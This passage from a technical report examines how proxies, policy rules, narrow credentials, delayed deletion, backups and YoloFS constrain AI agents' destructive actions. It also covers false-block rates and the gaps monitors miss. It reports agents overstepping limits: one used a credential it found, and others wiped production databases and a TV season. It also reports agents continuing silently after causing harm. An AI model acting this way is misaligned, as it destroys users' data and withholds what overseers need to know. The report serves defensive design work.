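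Latency varies much more among commercial and open-source gateways. In *GatewayBench* (2026), the average tool call took between about 0.1 and 5.4 seconds, depending on the gateway and the number of tools behind it. The slowest gateway returned long lists of servers and tools whenever the agent searched for one.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) reports that a model usually takes between half a second and 30 seconds to respond, so few users would notice an extra tenth of a second per call. Over a session of 300 calls, even the slowest of Shaw's four positions would add less than half a minute. Refusals add more time, because the agent has to reconsider and make further calls. FORGE added less than 7% to the typical running time of the customer-service tasks. In a medical research system whose agents had to obtain approval before each set of queries, it added about 20% to the running time and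 22% to the model cost.

### False blocks and the work of writing rules

Of the baggage gate's 42 blocks, 40 were wrong, which a count of blocks alone would not have shown. Tether, the monitor for shell commands, had a false-block rate of 4.7%, about half the 9.7% rate of an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode on the same runs.

The drawbacks of stricter rules can far outweigh their benefits. Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. One checked whether the user had asked for each action and where its target came from. The other blocked any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted text.

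| Policy | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Check each action's origin | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| Refuse after untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The stricter policy prevented hardly any additional attacks and stopped the agent from completing about half of the tasks it had managed under the looser policy. Even the looser policy, the better of the two, stopped the agent from completing about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise do.

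Good rules take effort to write. Tether's test policy has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions. Sistla and colleagues had a language model draft it, tried each draft on runs from the benchmarks and revised it until it stopped blocking too much harmless work. An organisation writing its first policy should therefore expect a false-block rate above 4.7%. Sistla and colleagues also note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years to develop; a row limit on one database would take far less work.

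The rules then need upkeep because tools change. *SchemaCaps* concerns updates that don't break any existing call but let the agent do more. For example, a deletion tool might gain an optional setting that also removes linked records, and a rule written for the old version would not mention that setting. The *SchemaCaps* proxy compares the old and new descriptions of each changed tool and can suspend the tool, hiding it from the model. The comparison usually takes 22 milliseconds, but it took 10.5 seconds in the worst case. Agents can't use a suspended tool until somebody decides that the new version is acceptable.

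### A new point of failure and a new store of data

If the proxy or its policy service stops working, the organisation can either refuse every call or let calls through unchecked. Refusing stops the agents' work, while letting calls through removes the protection when nobody expects it to be missing. Reddy and colleagues chose to let calls through when a gate's code crashed. The system Shaw tested also does this by default, and it raises an alert. Refusing is the better choice for destructive actions, since a delayed cleanup does less harm than an unchecked one, but reads could continue.

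A fault can also affect one position without affecting the others. Shaw, who built the tested system, sent the same requests through all four positions, expecting the same decision and the same record each time. The results matched in 1,865 comparisons per run. But for a few unusual argument values, the hook never consulted the policy, which was correct. Sessions set to refuse in such cases blocked the call without recording a decision, while other sessions didn't stop it and only increased a counter. Shaw found the fault with 1,360 automatically generated tests after hand-written ones had missed it.

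The log can also expose sensitive data. In Shaw's system, each record contains the request sent to the policy service, including the tool's arguments. For a database, these might include customers' email addresses or account numbers, so one log could hold sensitive data from every system the agents use. Dhuri's gate recorded the type of request, its address, the rule that applied and whether a credential was attached, but not the credential or the body of the message. As a result, Dhuri couldn't tell from the log whether the blocked requests to the planted address contained the agent's token. An organisation that wants to investigate incidents has to store more than this, and then limit who can read the log and how long it keeps the entries.

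### What a proxy doesn't receive or can't interpret

A proxy governs only the traffic that passes through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and predicts which ones a check would cover from each of several positions. A gateway in front of networked tool servers is certain to cover only one. A check in the operating system's kernel could cover at least 13, but it receives only low-level events, such as a file being opened, without the tool's name or the session the event belongs to. Toyoda and colleagues confirmed these predictions on four routes. The operating-system product they tested covered less than its position would allow.

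They also found that adding a gateway to a harness's own checks gave more detail about some calls but covered no additional routes. An organisation that installs several checks may therefore examine the same calls several times and miss others.

Even when a call passes through the proxy, the proxy may not be able to tell from the text what a shell command or raw SQL query will do. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) points out that a network proxy that checks only destinations would have to decrypt and inspect the traffic to tell one operation from another. Doing so would expose the content to one more program.

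The form in which an action is written also affects checks that use a model. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) presented actions either as typed calls, with a tool name and separate arguments, or as shell commands, keeping the user's request and the action's effect the same. On actions from AgentDojo, four of the five specialised guard models blocked more harmless actions when they were written as shell commands, by 21 to 47 percentage points. The fifth guard model and the leading general-purpose models hardly changed. Converting the commands back into typed calls removed the difference. The conversion relied on every command in the test following one fixed pattern, so it wouldn't work for arbitrary code.

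### Credentials that only the proxy holds

An organisation can narrow the first gap by keeping the service's credentials out of the agent's reach. In Docker's sandboxes, according to its documentation, the agent sees a placeholder instead of the password or key. If the agent sends a request to a declared service, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real credential. The service rejects requests that arrive by any other route because they have no valid credential, so nobody has to find and close each of those routes.

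This arrangement fails if the agent can find another valid credential, as the PocketOS agent did. It also limits which services the agent can use. Docker's proxy adds credentials only over encrypted connections and only for services that someone has declared, so an agent that needs a new service has to wait for someone to set it up.

Collecting the credentials in one place makes that place more valuable to an attacker. In *CapSeal* (2026), a single component grants permissions, enforces them and records their use. This makes it easier to ensure that every use of a secret is checked, but a flaw in that component could expose all the secrets. A draft internet standard by Kenneth Hartman, summarised by agentgateway (2026), recommends that the component handing out credentials leave all decisions on requests to a separate component, which never touches a credential. The organisation must then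 run two programs and keep them connected.

Keeping the credential in a proxy doesn't make a request safe, because a proxy that adds the credential to every request for a declared service will also add it to deletions. The proxy still has to check the operation, unless the credential doesn't permit deletion.

### Typed tools in place of general ones

Typed tools such as `delete_customers` narrow the second gap, but the agent can then do only what somebody has built a tool for. A company that replaced raw SQL completely would need a tool for every question a developer might ask of the database.

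Coding agents would lose more than most from tool restrictions, since they run whatever programs a project uses. AWS's Strands Box replaces the ordinary shell with a restricted one. Sistla and colleagues couldn't test it on their two benchmarks of software and system administration work, partly because it doesn't run arbitrary Linux programs. Withholding tools hurts performance even in simpler settings. When a model chose in advance which tools an AgentDojo agent could use for each task, successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 3.1%, but completed tasks fell from 83.7% to 73.4%.

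A company can avoid much of this loss by letting the agent keep a general SQL tool for queries and giving it typed tools for deletions. Developers' questions are hard to predict, but the deletions an agent legitimately needs are usually few and repetitive. The proxy can't reliably recognise a deletion in a raw query, so the database has to reject any deletion that arrives through the general tool.

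## Limiting credentials and making deletion reversible

If the agent's login doesn't have permission to delete data, the database rejects a deletion even when a person has approved the command by mistake and a proxy has forwarded it. A restricted login therefore limits what the agent can reach. If a deletion still goes through, delayed deletion, snapshots and backups limit what the user loses.

Like the row limit, a credential that allows deletion can't stop an agent from deleting the wrong 240 customers, so the company needs a copy of the data to restore them. But if the user had only asked the agent to count customers, a read-only login would have blocked the deletion, and the company would not have needed to restore any data.

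### Narrower credentials

An administrator can narrow a credential by operation, by kind of resource or by place. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a read-only login takes two lines:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_read LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
GRANT SELECT ON customers, orders TO agent_read;
```

With this login, a `DELETE` on either table fails even if the agent hides it in a script. A filter that allows any query beginning with `SELECT` is weaker because, as Waghmare and Sufi (2026) warn in *Can You Undo It?*, such a query can call a function that changes data. The login has a smaller version of this gap because a database owner can set a function to run with the owner's permissions.

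Akamai's cloud service separates permissions by kind of resource. Deleting a storage volume requires the `volumes:read_write` permission, according to Akamai's *Delete a volume*. A token for changing web domains, like the one the PocketOS agent found, wouldn't need it. But the same permission covers both deleting a volume and changing it in other ways.

Going by its *Public API*, Railway limits tokens by where they can be used, so a token for a staging environment should fail on a production volume. Workspace tokens bypass the rules about which employees can open which projects, and Railway's *Access groups* advises treating them as administrator access. In August 2026, dimau asked for a read-only token in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*. The accepted answer was that Railway has none, and it suggested instructing the agent to ask before destructive actions, which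 leaves the decision to the model.

Separate credentials for production help most when an agent is wrong about where it is working. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data. If the agent's login had worked only on the test database, it would have received an error, unless it found a login with broader access on the same machine.

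### How Railway delays a deletion

Railway (2025) announced a way to recover deleted volumes in August of that year. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains what happens when someone deletes a volume from the dashboard:

1. Railway checks that the person is an administrator and, if they use two-factor authentication, asks for the second factor.
2. It records a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators.
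3. A background process waits for a cancellation. If one arrives, the process clears the deletion time and restores the volume.
4. If none arrives, the process disconnects the services that use the volume and destroys the data on disk.

If the process hits an error, it clears the deletion time and reports the failure, so a fault during the wait preserves the data.

Until the end of April 2026, deletions through the API skipped the wait. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) reported a similar loss on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its database, and did not mention an agent. Two volumes attached at the same location were stopping a database from starting, and the user used the API to delete the one that held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

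API deletions now wait 48 hours too, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026). Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting a volume's backups. PocketOS's founder knew of his loss within a day, so under these rules he could have cancelled the deletion himself.

The delay doesn't cover every way of losing a volume's contents. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) had replaced a database volume on 7 May, and the reply on Railway's forum was that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period but a wiped one has "no path forward". An SQL `DELETE` doesn't trigger the delay either, because it removes rows and leaves the volume in place. The delay is also useful only if the agent can't shorten it. Railway's background process accepts one signal that overrides the delay and another that cancels the deletion, so the company has to control who can send either.

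Delaying deletion means that a volume keeps taking up space. *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* describes a user who couldn't redeploy a service because the old volume still counted towards a resource limit. Grace periods differ between providers. NetApp's *Protection against accidental volume deletion* gives a default of at least 12 hours, while Akamai warns that deleting a volume can't be undone.

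### Backups the agent can't delete

When the data is already gone, or the volume is intact but its contents are wrong, the user needs an earlier copy. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes three kinds:

| Copy | What it restores | Survives permanent deletion of the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Volume backup | The whole volume as it was at a daily, weekly or monthly snapshot | No |
| Point-in-time recovery | The database at any chosen moment in roughly the last four weeks | No |
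| Exported dump | The database as it was at the last export | Yes, if stored elsewhere |

Point-in-time recovery is a good way to restore the 240 wrongly deleted customer records. Railway creates a second copy of the database as it was the minute before the deletion, and the company copies the missing rows back while the original keeps running. Restoring last night's snapshot would also recover the records, but it would discard every order placed since then.

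An exported dump protects the data only if the agent's credential can't also delete it. Railway's guide recommends a separate storage bucket, either on Railway or with another provider, but its example creates the bucket inside the same project. An account token that can delete the volume can probably delete that bucket too, so using another provider is safer.

Railway advises customers to restore a dump into a scratch database on a schedule and note how long the restore took and how old the dump was. The restore time shows how long an outage would last, and the dump's age shows how much recent work would be lost. Many teams learn these numbers during an incident. In October, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted a finished television season, and the backups also failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit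 weeks before release*.

### YoloFS: changes that wait for the user

A file system can protect files on the developer's own machine by holding back the agent's changes, so that there is nothing to restore. YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues built for Linux, sits between the agent and the ordinary file system. When the agent edits an existing file, YoloFS copies it to a separate store and changes the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks the path as empty and leaves the original alone. The agent can still build and test with its changes in place. At the end, the user reviews a list of added, modified, deleted and renamed files and either discards the changes or commits them, which the agent can't do.

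YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can then notice damage that was not obvious from the command's text and return to an earlier snapshot.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did harm, such as a code checker that deleted source files. They used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gave it no extra warning. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks and accepted the changes in the other three. In one of those three, a deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal behaviour.

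The user could still have rejected the changes in those three tasks, but no person reviewed them in the experiment. Damage that looked reasonable to the agent might also look reasonable to a hurried developer. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion would have been easy to spot.

A second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single file operation such as copying or deleting.

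| | Tasks completed | Prompts per task | Prompts in all (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% (111) | 0.4 | 45 |
| Claude Code alone | 98% (110) | 0.9 | 100 |
| Codex | 100% (112) | 0.4 | 45 |

YoloFS removed the prompts for work inside the project, where mistakes stay reversible, and kept most of the prompts for files elsewhere. Codex showed equally few prompts because its sandbox lets the agent write freely in the project, but those writes take effect immediately. The YoloFS count excludes the review at the end of a session. The other count dates from when Claude Code asked about most commands, so the gap would be smaller with today's default.

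One review per session is less tiring than dozens of prompts, and it shows the actual changes to the files rather than the text of a command. Users can still approve it out of habit without reading it. In one speed test that built the Linux kernel, a single commit covered more than 100,000 files, a list too long for anyone to read. Putting deletions and overwritten files at the top would help, though no experiment has measured how carefully people review such lists. After a commit, YoloFS no longer protects the old versions, so the user has to rely on backups.

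### What undo can't bring back

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring something exactly: a complete record of the earlier state must exist, the person or program that acted must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. A sent email fails the last requirement even if the sender deletes it from the server. A leaked password fails it too, because its owner can replace it but can't undo what someone did with it in the meantime. YoloFS therefore has rules for reading as well as writing. By default, it asks before an agent's command opens anything in the user's home directory, where keys are usually stored, and denies access if nobody answers.

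Undoing an agent's change can also destroy other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text exactly but erased the later change. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit. When the two edits overlapped, the merge stopped and left the conflict unresolved. Similarly, in a shared database, removing a table that an agent created also removes any rows colleagues have since added.

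A waiting period helps only a user who notices in time. In *Deleted data*, willykleitinho asked on Railway's forum about two volumes a day after their deletion date and learned they were "gone for good". Among the public reports that Zhong and colleagues could classify, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% were still unaware when someone else reported it. Unnoticed losses rarely reach an issue tracker, so the true share of late discoveries is probably higher.

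Agents don't reliably warn users. In 68% of the reports that showed the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Even when an agent mentions a doubt, it may be too late. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested requests that matched more than one record. In one setting, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in its final message in 63% of the runs where it made an irreversible cancellation, but by then the cancellation had gone through. A 48-hour delay would have made that message useful.

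The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to erase personal data without undue delay when a person makes a valid request. It normally allows a month to respond, so a 48-hour wait before permanent deletion causes little difficulty. Backups are harder to reconcile with the regulation, because restoring one would bring back the data of every customer erased since it was made. Railway keeps monthly backups for 89 days, according to Railway's *Backups*. A company that relies on long-lived backups needs to keep a separate list of erasures so it can repeat them after each restore.

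### Asking only about what can't be undone

If a user can reliably reverse an action, the harness or proxy can let it run and tell the user afterwards. That saves the user's attention for actions that can't be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi grade reversibility on a scale from R0 to R4. R0 covers calls that change nothing, R1 covers changes that the user can restore exactly, and R2 covers changes that leave a small difference after they are reversed. R4 covers disclosures to outsiders and any call the software doesn't recognise. Their software prompts a person about every call rated R2 or higher and leaves the rest to the harness's usual rules.

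The class depends on the service as well as the call. Railway's `volumeDelete` was irreversible in April and recoverable in May, although the request was the same. An organisation can also make a call safer by saving the affected data first. A proxy could copy the 240 customer records before forwarding the request to delete them, and hold the request if the copy fails. Waghmare and Sufi require the copy to come first, but they don't treat it as making up for side effects that the deletion triggers, such as payments or messages. Before a call runs, *POLAR* (2026) works out the steps that would reverse it, so that a reviewer can inspect them before approving the call.

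How many prompts this would save is uncertain. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible implies two or three prompts in a session of 300 calls. But a model made that estimate from the calls, with little information about the systems behind them, so it couldn't tell whether a backup existed. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs from benchmarks of office and customer-service work, their software would have prompted the user 1,904 times. A simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have done so 1,895 times. Saving a copy before eligible file changes removed only one of those prompts. It may remove more in coding, where much of the work is file edits that a system like YoloFS can hold back, but the replay didn't include any coding.

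People also disagree about what counts as reversible. Sufi reviewed a sample of the project's draft labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, and only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft. Of the other 73, 67 were stricter. The disagreements were partly about who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change. An organisation has to settle these questions for its own systems before it removes a prompt.

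Actions that destroy the means of recovery need the strictest rule. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* shows that the API can delete backups as well as volumes. If an agent deletes the backups, it does no visible harm at first, but the next mistaken deletion will be permanent. A coding agent seldom has a good reason to delete backups, wipe a volume or cut short a waiting period, so its credential should not allow any of these, even with a user's approval.
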